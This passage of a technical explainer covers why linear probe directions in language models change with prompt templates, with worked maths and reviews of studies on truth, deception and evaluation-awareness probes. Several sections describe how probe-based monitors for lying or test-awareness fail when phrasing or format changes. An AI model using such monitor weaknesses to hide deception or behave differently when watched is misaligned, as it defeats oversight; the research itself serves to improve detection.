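# Template dependence in linear probes: why directions for the same concept differ between prompt datasets

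## Probes, templates and directions

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label from a neural network's internal activations. For a language model, the label might be whether a statement is true, whether an assistant is lying, or whether a prompt is part of a test. Training yields a direction, a vector in activation space along which one class tends to score higher than the other. Many papers treat this vector as the model's representation of the concept behind the label.

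Template dependence is the tendency of a concept's probe direction to change with the wording of the prompts used to find it. Two research groups can probe the same model for the same concept using different prompts, and each can separate its two classes almost perfectly, but the directions they find may still be quite different.

### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how the layers change these vectors. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream equals the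 token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. In probing, an activation is the value of the stream at one token position and one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model used in several probing studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 entries per position.

The layers also move information between positions through components called attention heads, which copy it from earlier tokens into the current token's stream. The activation at the end of a sentence therefore depends on all the text before it, and the same sentence produces different activations after different instructions. Elhage and colleagues add that information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. The same vector can thus contain both traces of the wording and what the model has computed about the content.

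Single entries of the vector have no fixed meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the model's weights to match without changing its behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine many entries.

### From prompts to vectors

A probing dataset is a set of labeled prompts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), for example, uses 1,594 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false, with 1,116 for training and 478 for testing. Researchers run each prompt through the model once and save the activations. A 50-token prompt gives 50 vectors at every layer, but the probe needs a single score per prompt, so researchers have to choose a layer and a way to select or combine the tokens.

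Researchers choose which layer to probe in different ways. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) take one from the middle of the model. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) tried all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the earliest one with the best score on held-back parts of the training data. For deception this was layer 12, but every layer from 11 to 20 scored close to the maximum, so accuracy on the training prompts did little to narrow the choice.

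Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a causal test instead. They ran a model on a prompt that ended in a false statement, replaced one activation with its counterpart from a nearly identical prompt that ended in a true one, and measured how far the model's output moved towards "TRUE". Replacing the activation at the statement's last word or full stop had a strong effect, and they took their activations from the full stop. When they used the last word, the largest variation in the data sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

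Linear probes commonly use either the activation at the final token or mean pooling, which averages over all the tokens of interest. For a linear probe, averaging the activations and then scoring the result is equivalent to scoring every token and averaging the scores. Whether last-token probes or mean pooling works better depends on where in the text the two classes differ. Bajwa and Poesio found last-token probes best for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, because the replies in that dataset share a fixed opening and differ only near the end, so averaging diluted the difference. Mean pooling worked better for high-stakes situations, where the evidence can lie anywhere in a conversation.

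### Two ways to get a direction

The simpler method is the difference of means, which some papers call mass-mean probing. With $\mu^+$ for the average activation of the positive class and $\mu^-$ for that of the negative class, the direction is

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-.$$

A new activation $x$ receives the score $w^\top x$, its inner product with the direction. Subtracting the class means cancels whatever the two classes share on average and keeps every feature whose average differs, whether or not it relates to the intended concept. Researchers often scale the vector to length one, since its length doesn't affect how activations are ranked. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this and, for yes-or-no decisions, sets the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes.

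Logistic regression fits the direction by training. It models the probability of a positive label as

$$p(y = 1 \mid x) = \sigma(w^\top x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and adjusts $w$ and the constant $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The points with probability one half form a flat boundary between the classes, and $w$ is perpendicular to that boundary.

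The two methods can disagree on the same data. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with a model that represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not perpendicular. If the feature varies independently of truth, it averages out and the difference of means recovers the truth direction. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from the truth direction, because the tilt reduces the unrelated feature's interference with the classification. With unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, this direction becomes $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how activations vary within a class. A logistic probe's direction therefore depends on the variation within each class as well as on the class averages.

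The training algorithm can also affect a probe's direction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out that when a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, logistic regression has no finite best solution unless large weights are penalised. Without that penalty, different optimisers reach different directions from the same data.

### Scoring a probe and comparing two directions

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one:

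$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(w^\top x^+ > w^\top x^-).$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5 the ranking is reversed, so a probe with an AUROC near 0 separates the classes very well but in the wrong order. Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in early layers, where a probe trained on plain statements about cities ranked false negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in France") above true ones. The AUROC needs no threshold because it depends only on order. This is convenient here because a threshold that suits one dataset or method may be useless for another.

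Transfer means testing a probe on a dataset it was not trained on, without refitting it. If $w_A$ comes from dataset A and the examples $x_B$ from dataset B, the transfer score is

$$\text{AUROC}_{A \to B} = \Pr(w_A^\top x_B^+ > w_A^\top x_B^-).$$

The score from A to B can differ from the score from B to A. A probe can also score much lower on a new dataset than on its own data, as Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes did. Their training prompts told the assistant that it was honest or deceptive and then had it begin to state a fact. Three of the five probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out prompts of the same kind. The best of the five reached only 0.706 on Roleplaying, a dataset in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. But four of them stayed above 0.95 on a third dataset, AI Liar. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the assistant's words are identical in both classes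 and only the instructions before them differ.

Cosine similarity compares the two vectors themselves:

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top w_B}{\lVert w_A \rVert \, \lVert w_B \rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The formula uses no test data and weights every dimension equally. However, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that activations may vary appreciably along only a small fraction of the dimensions.

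### Template, framing and domain

Prompt datasets for the same concept can differ in their template, their framing or their domain. A template is the fixed wording and layout into which the varying content goes, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." Framing is text around the content that tells the model what situation it is in or what task it has. The domain is the topic or type of task. Starting from "The city of Paris is in France.", one can change each while leaving the others more or less alone:

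| What changes | The new prompt |
|---|---|
| Template | France is home to the city of Paris. |
| Framing | Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer: |
| Domain | The organ of Corti is in the ear. |

The framing example comes from Poulis and colleagues, who call it a "prompt template"; other papers speak of a "wrapper".

Real datasets seldom differ in only one way. Marks and Tegmark built each of their curated datasets on a fixed template and topic, so moving from their city statements to their Spanish vocabulary statements ("The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'") changes both. If a probe fails on the second dataset, a researcher cannot tell from the failure alone which change caused it.

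The role of framing also differs between concepts. In a truth dataset, the same question can precede both true and false statements, so the label depends on the statement. For evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, the standard method is to contrast prompts presented explicitly as tests with prompts that read like ordinary use. Here the framing determines the label. In Bajwa and Poesio's deception training set, the two classes likewise differ only in whether the assistant is described as honest or deceptive. Researchers cannot remove the framing for such concepts without removing the contrast, so they have to choose some wording for it.

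### One concept, several directions

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how much that choice matters by placing identical tasks inside different pairs of framings, in which one framing announces a test and the other announces ordinary use. Two directions from the same pair, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of about 0.37, or an angle of roughly 68 degrees. Last-token activations gave similar values (0.98 and 0.35), so the gap does not arise merely because averaging activations across tokens includes the framing's own tokens.

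The ten models behind these figures are small, with at most seven billion parameters, and Noël wrote the framings himself. Within that range, sampling error is unlikely to explain why the directions differ between framings. Each direction barely moved when the tasks changed but moved a great deal when the framing did, even though every framing pair named the same contrast.

Template dependence is a problem for claims that rest on a single direction. Marks and Tegmark conclude that larger models have a more abstract notion of truth, one that applies across varied sentence structures and topics, though later work disputes how far this holds. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) derives an "evaluation awareness" direction in each of six open-weight models and adds it to their activations to push the models towards or away from that state. Noël notes that other groups compare models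 by how well such a direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones, and examine whether the score grows with model size. All of these interpretations assume that the direction represents the concept. If much of it reflects the prompts instead, a difference between two models may partly come from how each responds to one researcher's phrasing.

Probes are also useful as monitors. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes matched or beat small language models at detecting high-stakes conversations, with far less computation. Google has deployed probes against misuse in its Gemini models. In the research behind that deployment, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. A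 change of template poses a similar danger for a monitor, because its users do not write in the format of its training set. A deception probe that has learned the format of its training prompts could score perfectly in testing and still miss a lie phrased differently.

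## How two accurate probes can point in different directions

Two accurate probes for one concept can differ sharply even under a very simple model of activations, in which the template and the label each add a vector to the residual stream. Take one layer and one token position, and suppose the same statements appear under several templates. The activation of a prompt with template $t$ and label $y$ is then

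$$x = o_t + y\,(s + u_t) + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is $+\tfrac12$ for a true statement and $-\tfrac12$ for a false one. The template offset $o_t$ is a shift that the template gives to both classes alike. The shared axis $s$ is the part of the label difference that stays the same under every template considered. The template-specific axis $u_t$ also follows the label, but it changes or disappears when the template does. The noise $\varepsilon$ covers everything else that varies between prompts, such as the city a statement mentions, and averages zero in each class.

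The two values of $y$ are one unit apart, so the difference of means within template $t$ is

$$w_t = \mu_t^+ - \mu_t^- = s + u_t.$$

The offset cancels, however large it is, but the template-specific axis remains because, within one template, activations along it vary with the label exactly as they do along the shared axis. More prompts from the same template would only give a more precise estimate of the sum of the two axes.

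The offset matters again when someone applies the probe to another template $t'$. A threshold set halfway between the two classes' average scores lies at $w_t^\top o_t$, but the halfway point under the new template is $w_t^\top o_{t'}$, so the threshold is off by $w_t^\top(o_{t'} - o_t)$. If this error is larger than half the gap between the classes' average scores on the new template, both averages fall on the same side of the threshold and the probe gives nearly every prompt the same label. This shift doesn't change the AUROC, because adding a constant to every score preserves their order.

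### A worked example

Suppose activations have three coordinates. Under template A the class difference is (1, 2, 0), and under template B it is (1, 0, 2). The first coordinate is the shared axis, and each template has one further coordinate of its own. Let template A have no offset and let template B shift both classes by (0, 2, 2). The two difference-of-means probes then score the four groups of prompts as follows:

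| Group | Mean activation | Score from probe A (threshold 0) | Score from probe B (threshold 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A, true | (0.5, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Template A, false | (−0.5, −1, 0) | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Template B, true | (0.5, 2, 3) | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Template B, false | (−0.5, 2, 1) | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Both probes separate their own classes cleanly. The class means are $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ apart under either template. If the noise in each coordinate is independent with a standard deviation of 0.25, each mean lies about 4.5 standard deviations from the boundary, and a probe mislabels about four prompts in a million. Yet the cosine similarity of the two directions is only

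$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{1\cdot 1 + 2\cdot 0 + 0\cdot 2}{\sqrt5\,\sqrt5} = \frac15,$$

which is an angle of about 78 degrees. The thresholds fail as well. Probe A calls every template B prompt true and probe B calls every template A prompt false, although each still scores the other template's true statements higher on average.

The same calculation works for any lengths. Let the shared axis have length $a$, and let the two template-specific axes have length $b$ and be perpendicular to the shared axis and to each other. The inner product of the two directions is then $a^2$, each direction has length $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, and

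$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

In the example, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. With $a = b$, the cosine would be 0.5. Noël's average cosine of 0.37 between framing pairs would correspond to template-specific parts about 1.3 times as long as the shared part, if his activations had this simple structure. Real template-specific axes need not be perpendicular, so the general numerator is $a^2 + u_A^\top u_B$. The cosine is therefore higher when two templates alter the label difference in similar ways and lower, possibly below zero, when they alter it in opposite ways.

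High accuracy within each template does not ensure that the two probes point in similar directions. The distance between the class means is $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, so increasing $b$, the length of the template-specific part, moves the means further apart. This makes each probe more accurate on its own data but lowers the cosine between the two probes. With $b = 0$, the example's class means would be 1 apart and the probes would be identical.

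The two directions alone aren't enough to identify the part they share. Their inner product determines the length of the shared part but not its direction. In the example, the vector (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) works as well as (1, 0, 0), because subtracting it from each class difference also leaves two remainders that are perpendicular to it and to each other. The first coordinate is the shared part only because the example defines it that way. With a real model, researchers would need more templates to narrow down the candidates.

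### The template-specific axis as an interaction

Statisticians call a term like $u_t$ an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable (the label) depends on the value of another (the template). With only two templates, one can rewrite the model using a variable $\tau$ that is $+1$ for template A and $-1$ for template B:

$$x = o_\tau + y\,(m + \tau v) + \varepsilon, \qquad m = \tfrac12(w_A + w_B), \quad v = \tfrac12(w_A - w_B).$$

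In the example, $m$ is (1, 1, 1) and $v$ is (0, 1, −1). Along $v$, the group means score $+1$ for true statements under A and false ones under B, and $-1$ for the other two groups. The direction $v$ separates the labels perfectly under both templates, but in opposite orders. Across all four groups, it tracks the exclusive or (XOR) of "is true" and "uses template B", which holds when exactly one of them does. If a model's activations contain a linearly readable XOR of label and template, a probe trained on a single template can pick it up, because within one template the XOR matches either the label or its negation.

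A forum post by Marks (2024), *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, tested whether language models contain such directions. Marks had doubted Rohin Shah's remark that models often represent the XOR of two features even when they have no obvious use for it, and ran experiments to refute it. He put "Alice:" in front of half of his city statements and "Bob:" in front of the other half, and included a negated version of each statement. He then trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B's activations at the final full stop. In every case he tried, the probes predicted XORs with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy, including the XOR of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not", which has no natural meaning. Probes could still predict that XOR after he subtracted the negated statements' average activation from each negated statement and did the same for the plain statements,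 a step that stops any linear probe from detecting negation itself.

Marks drew a worrying conclusion about probes. Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on data in which some unrelated feature never varies. The truth direction and the direction for the XOR of truth and that feature then predict the labels equally well, and the probe mixes the two. When the unrelated feature flips, the XOR part reverses. If both parts are equally strong they cancel, and the probe falls to 50% accuracy. In the notation above, with $m$ and $v$ perpendicular,

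$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

If the main part and the XOR part are equally long, the cosine between the two probe directions is zero. If the XOR part is half as long as the main part, the cosine is 0.6. The worked example gives (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), again 1/5. The unrelated feature makes the directions differ without being a confound. It never varies within a probe's training data, so it cannot be correlated with the label there.

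Some changes of wording do little harm to a probe, although the argument at full strength predicts that almost any change would make it fail. Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, but transfer from plain to negated statements was much worse. His preferred explanation was that XOR directions exist but are weaker than those of basic features. In his data, negation and the name lay along the first and third largest directions of variation, while their XOR began to appear only from about the sixth.

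Replies to the post offer several reasons for this difference in strength. Shah suggested that training devotes more of a model's resources to basic features because they are more useful for predicting text. He added that a probe containing some XOR can still classify every example correctly after the flip, provided the basic feature is stronger than the XOR. A commenter called Hoagy proposed that the model need not compute the XOR as a separate feature. Some attention heads help to write both features, and a head that contributes more to one contributes less to the other. The vector the model adds for "true" then depends slightly on what else is in the prompt, and a probe can use any systematic difference. This explanation fits templates most naturally, since changing the wording plausibly changes which heads carry the relevant information to the probed position.

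Marks also tested whether XORs arise merely because activations have so many dimensions. He shuffled the weights inside Llama-2-13B, which destroys what the model has learned but preserves many of its statistical properties. The name and the negation remained readable, but a probe for their XOR no longer exceeded 75% accuracy, which a probe can reach by detecting only whether at least one of the two is present. XORs in the intact model therefore seem to depend on learned computation. Fabien Roger's quick experiments with random networks complicate this conclusion slightly, because XORs became readable in those networks once the input contained many copies of each feature.

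The finding isn't universal. One commenter probed a different model for the XOR of the name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews and reached at most 75% accuracy, despite scoring above 90% on each feature alone. Another reported that accuracy in Pythia-70m, a model with 70 million parameters, exceeded 75% only at the last layer and at a single point in training. These checks were informal, and the first commenter expressed low confidence in the result. Together with Marks's experiments, they suggest that such interactions are common in larger models but vary greatly in strength.

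*Compressed Computation* (2025) later gave a more exact account, using a toy network that computes the logical AND of pairs of inputs. A linear readout of the network's neurons can recover either a single input or the XOR of two inputs, but the XOR needs much larger weights. Based on the coefficients in the paper, its readout vector is about 2.4 times as long. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so when the two readouts agree on the training data, it favours the single-input readout.

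The penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the additive model, the shortest weight vector that achieves a given gap between the class means is parallel to $s + u_t$, so it keeps the template-specific part $u_t$ in proportion to its length. A short $u_t$ tilts the probe only slightly away from $s$, but one as long as in the worked example mostly determines the probe's direction.

### Different directions from the same data

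So far we have considered only one direction per dataset, the difference of means. Logistic regression can give a different direction on the same activations, as Marks and Tegmark illustrate.

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the mistake with two measurement channels. The first records the signal of interest plus a strong distractor, such as a heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor:

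$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

Here $s$ and $d$ are single numbers that vary over time. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has weights (1, −1). The second channel gets a weight as large in magnitude as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

Their second example has Gaussian noise. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated, with covariance

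$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the class difference by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives optimal weights proportional to (1, 2), so the uninformative second channel gets twice the weight of the informative first one. This improves the probe because the second channel helps to predict the noise in the first. The correlation between score and label rises from 0.83 with the first channel alone to 0.92 with both. The cosine between the optimal weight vector and the class difference is only 0.45.

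Haufe and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A forward model describes how the data arise from the label, as the additive equation at the start of this section does, and its vectors can be read as the label's effect on each channel. A backward model computes the label from the data, and its weights mix the label's effect with whatever is needed to suppress noise. For a linear probe with weights $w$, they recover the forward description by multiplying by the covariance of the data:

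$$a \propto \operatorname{Cov}(x)\, w.$$

They call $a$ the activation pattern. In the Gaussian example it comes out proportional to (1, 0), which is the true class difference.

Templates can therefore change a probe in a second way, by changing how the noise is correlated. Suppose two templates have the same difference between class means, (1, 0), and the noise in both coordinates has variance 1, but its correlation is 0.8 under the first template and −0.8 under the second. The optimal weights are proportional to (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8), and their cosine is about 0.22, even though neither template has a template-specific axis. A low cosine between logistic probes is therefore weaker evidence that a concept's representation has changed than a low cosine between the differences in class means.

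*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) measures how far probe weights diverge from activation patterns in language models. The researchers saved activations while a model reasoned through a question step by step, inserted each one into a second run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used 150 logistic probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, to predict this outcome from the saved activations. The median cosine between a probe's weight vector and its activation pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B. By contrast, the median cosine between the activation pattern and the difference of means was 0.99 in both models.

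The weights were also less stable. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, so any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. For the least similar pair of versions, the median cosine was 0.82 for Llama and 0.84 for Qwen, against 0.99 for patterns and for differences of means. Some of the disagreement between two logistic probes can therefore come from the choice of training questions, even when the task and the prompt layout stay the same. These probes were only moderately accurate, with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.80, so near-perfect probes might not disagree this much.

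Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt that asks for JSON and a user who asks for plain prose, and trained probes on the last prompt token to predict which instruction the reply would follow. They compared three estimators on this problem: the difference of means, the same difference multiplied by $\Sigma^{-1}$, and logistic regression.

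| Pair of estimators | Mean absolute cosine across layers |
|---|---|
| Difference of means and $\Sigma^{-1}$ version | 0.022 |
| Difference of means and logistic regression | 0.069 |
| $\Sigma^{-1}$ version and logistic regression | 0.296 |

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the smallest value in the table is not far above chance.

Unequal noise can produce cosines this low even when the coordinates are uncorrelated. Suppose the class difference is (10, 1) and the noise standard deviation is 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The classes are one standard deviation apart in each coordinate, so both are equally informative. But the difference of means points almost entirely along the first coordinate, while the $\Sigma^{-1}$ direction, (0.1, 1), points almost entirely along the second. The cosine between them is 0.20.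 If the first coordinate's class difference and standard deviation were both 91 instead of 10, the cosine would be 0.022. Language-model activations have a few dimensions with very high variance, and Mehrafarin and Konstas rescaled every dimension before training so that these would not dominate their probes.

By their own figures, Balp-Straffon and colleagues' three probes were not equally accurate, although they describe them that way. At their best layers, the difference of means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81, and the other two estimators, in the order introduced above, reached 0.97 and 0.92. A classifier that saw no activations, only the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side had which constraint, already reached 0.80, so the difference of means adds almost nothing to what can be predicted from those features. Its near-zero cosines with the other two probes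 therefore compare a weak probe with two strong ones. The cosine of 0.296 between the two strong probes is better evidence that accurate probes can have different directions on the same dataset.

Two directions from the same data can also have different effects on the model. Bajwa and Poesio added their deception directions to the activations of honest transcripts and measured how far the model moved towards answering "yes" when asked whether the assistant was being deceptive. They scaled each direction so that adding one unit would move the average honest activation to the average deceptive one. On the AI Liar scenarios, going from −2 to +2 units of the difference-of-means direction raised this measure from −0.064 to 0.046, where 1 would be the full gap between honest and deceptive transcripts. The logistic direction from the same training prompts lowered it from 0.087 to −0.087. Both effects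 are small, but they have opposite signs even though both directions nominally point from honest to deceptive.

### More dimensions than examples

A final source of disagreement is that the training data may not determine the direction at all. Marks trained his probes on 80% of 3,000 statements, or 2,400 activations with 5,120 entries each. The differences between 2,400 points can span at most 2,399 dimensions, so more than 2,700 independent directions remain along which the training data don't vary. Let $z$ be one of them and $w$ a probe that separates the classes. Then

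$$w' = w + c\,z$$

adds the same constant to every training score, whatever the number $c$, and with an adjusted threshold it classifies every training example as $w$ did. If $z$ has the same length as $w$ and is perpendicular to it, the cosine between the two probes is $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$, which becomes as small as one likes when $c$ grows. Perfect training accuracy means little in this situation anyway, because with fewer examples than dimensions a flat boundary can usually reproduce any assignment of labels, including a random one.

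Held-out examples rule out many of these alternatives, since new activations usually do vary along $z$ and a large $c$ would add noise to their scores. A penalty on large weights selects a single solution. Adding any multiple of $z$ makes the weight vector longer without improving any training score, so the penalty drives $c$ to zero, and the fitted probe is a combination of differences between its own training activations. Prompts written in another template produce different activations, so two penalised probes can each be the only best solution for their own dataset and still point in different directions.

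## When the template gives away the label

So far every template has contained both classes, so its offset cancelled when the probe compared them. Many datasets instead give each class its own template. In datasets for evaluation awareness, the test prompts usually come from benchmarks and the ordinary prompts from chat logs. The benchmark prompts often include lettered answer options. If they all do, and the chat prompts don't, a probe can separate the classes perfectly by detecting the options, whether or not the model represents anything about being tested.

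To state the condition exactly, let $p$ be the share of positive examples written in template A and $q$ the share of negative examples written in template A, with all the others in template B. The template confounds the label when $p \neq q$. In the additive model, the difference of means becomes

$$w = s + (p-q)(o_A - o_B) + \tfrac{p+q}{2}\,u_A + \left(1 - \tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)u_B.$$

The offsets cancel when both classes use the two templates in the same proportions, as they did with a single template ($p = q = 1$). If every positive example uses A and every negative one uses B, the full offset difference remains. The classes would then be separable even if $s$, $u_A$ and $u_B$ were all zero and the activations contained nothing about the concept.

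Suppose that the training set in the worked example contains only true statements under template A and false statements under template B. The difference of means is then (1, −1, −1), with a threshold of −2:

| Group | In the training set? | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A, true | yes | −0.5 | true |
| Template B, false | yes | −3.5 | false |
| Template A, false | no | 0.5 | true |
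| Template B, true | no | −4.5 | false |

With the same noise as before, the probe mislabels about three in 10,000 training prompts but almost every prompt in the two missing groups. Within either template, it ranks false statements above true ones (AUROC of about 0.05) because the offset difference outweighs the template-specific axes and reverses their signs. Testing on held-out prompts from the same dataset would not reveal these failures, since those prompts share the confound.

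Lie detection has the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for its own probe on a dataset in which a model answers truthfully under its default system prompt and falsely under a persona's system prompt. As the paper points out, the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly, so the researchers built a second version in which both the true and false answers follow the persona's prompt.

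### Crossing format with context

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested how much of an evaluation-awareness probe's score comes from format. The experiment varied context (whether a prompt is meant to test the model or to get its help) independently of format (whether the prompt has a rigid benchmark layout or reads like conversation).

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
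|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three exam-style benchmarks | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Conversational format | Opening turns from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning benchmark | Opening turns from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations |

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, rewrote only the requests that could sensibly take a benchmark's form. For the multiple-choice version, it had to add exactly four options, preserve the user's intent and avoid mentioning a test.

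Length could have given the label away too, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the ShareGPT requests only 113. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew an equal number of ShareGPT requests for each bin, which left 1,076 prompts on each side. The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT requests alone, as in earlier studies. A second, "paired" probe learned from all four cells, so format no longer predicted the label, and Devbunova tested it on a held-out fifth of the same data. At layer 24, the probes labelled these shares of each cell "evaluation":

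| Cell | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format, evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational format, evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Conversational format, deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark format, deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's labels follow format in all four cells. Its error rate on the rewritten requests stayed between 94.3% and 94.6% from layer 8 to layer 31. Tone had little effect on the labels. When Devbunova had the ShareGPT requests rewritten in academic prose without a benchmark layout, the probe labelled almost none of them "evaluation".

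An early version of the experiment understated the effect because DeepSeek-V3 had filled in an answer in some of the multiple-choice rewrites. The standard probe labelled only 55–70% of that version "evaluation". Removing the answers raised the figure to 94–95%.

### Did the second probe learn context?

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) takes the paired probe as evidence that decorrelating format from context recovers a genuine context signal. But context is still confounded with source, since every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT, in original or rewritten form, and no evaluation prompt does. A probe that detects the kinds of things people ask ChatGPT would produce the same four figures, and the held-out fifth of the prompts can't rule this out because it comes from the same sources. Length could also contribute, because it is matched only in the two cells used for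 the standard probe. The MuTual turns are shorter and the rewritten requests slightly longer.

The MuTual cell is the least convincing of the four. Devbunova describes it as a proxy, and an item cut down to its opening turn no longer contains the reasoning task. The remaining text gives a model little evidence that it is being tested. The standard probe's 0% is arguably correct there, and the paired probe's 100% suggests that this probe learned to recognise MuTual.

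A linear probe could easily do this. A flat boundary can split four tight clusters two against two in any of the three possible ways, unless their centres lie in a single plane. One of these splits puts benchmark questions and ordinary ShareGPT requests on one side, and MuTual turns and rewritten requests on the other, which matches neither context nor format. Training a probe on that meaningless split would be a useful check. If that probe did as well as the paired probe, the paired probe's accuracy would be no evidence of a context signal. It would be better still to train the paired probe on some benchmarks and one chat log, and test it on different benchmarks and a different chat log.

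Devbunova tested both probes on one kind of unfamiliar source, 920 harmful requests from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench. Neither probe labelled any of them "evaluation". If the label means "comes from a benchmark", the paired probe is wrong every time. But a model might not recognise these prompts as tests, in which case the probe could be right about what the model represents.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) base *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* on this distinction between a prompt's source and how the model interprets it, since a model may take a benchmark item for an ordinary request. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. Under a system prompt that stated the model's identity without mentioning testing, the sign appeared for 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 5.0% of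 HarmBench requests. Devbunova used a different model, but the paired probe showed a similar pattern, so the results on the 920 requests are inconclusive.

The same distinction affects the 94.5%. If a model takes four lettered options as a sign of a test, it should infer a test when a user's request is rewritten in that form. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Formatting and artificial-looking inputs made up over 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than five billion parameters, and about 60% of those given by the two largest models. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that stated reasons may not reflect what a model computes. Still, format may help lead a model to conclude that it is being tested, as well as confound attempts to detect that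 conclusion. Devbunova's experiment establishes that the standard probe follows format, but it can't show whether the probe detects the format itself or the model's inference from it.

### What word counts can predict

An easy way to look for a confound is to run a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the prompts' words and no activations. Noël ran one on a set of 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which several evaluation-awareness studies use to score their probes. Its "testing" prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and its "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier using the counts of 725 words reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts, compared with an average of 0.515 with scrambled labels and 0.595 with prompt length alone. The most useful words included "choice" and "choices" for testing, and "write", "message" and "me" for deployment.

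This classifier learned from the labels of the scoring set, whereas the published probes came from other prompts, so Noël doesn't use the comparison to rank them. The result instead shows a weakness of the dataset, which is that any direction that correlates with multiple-choice format can score well on these prompts. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found evaluation awareness.

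Baselines of this kind do well on some concepts and less well on others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares a word-based classifier with probes carried over from one model to another without new labels:

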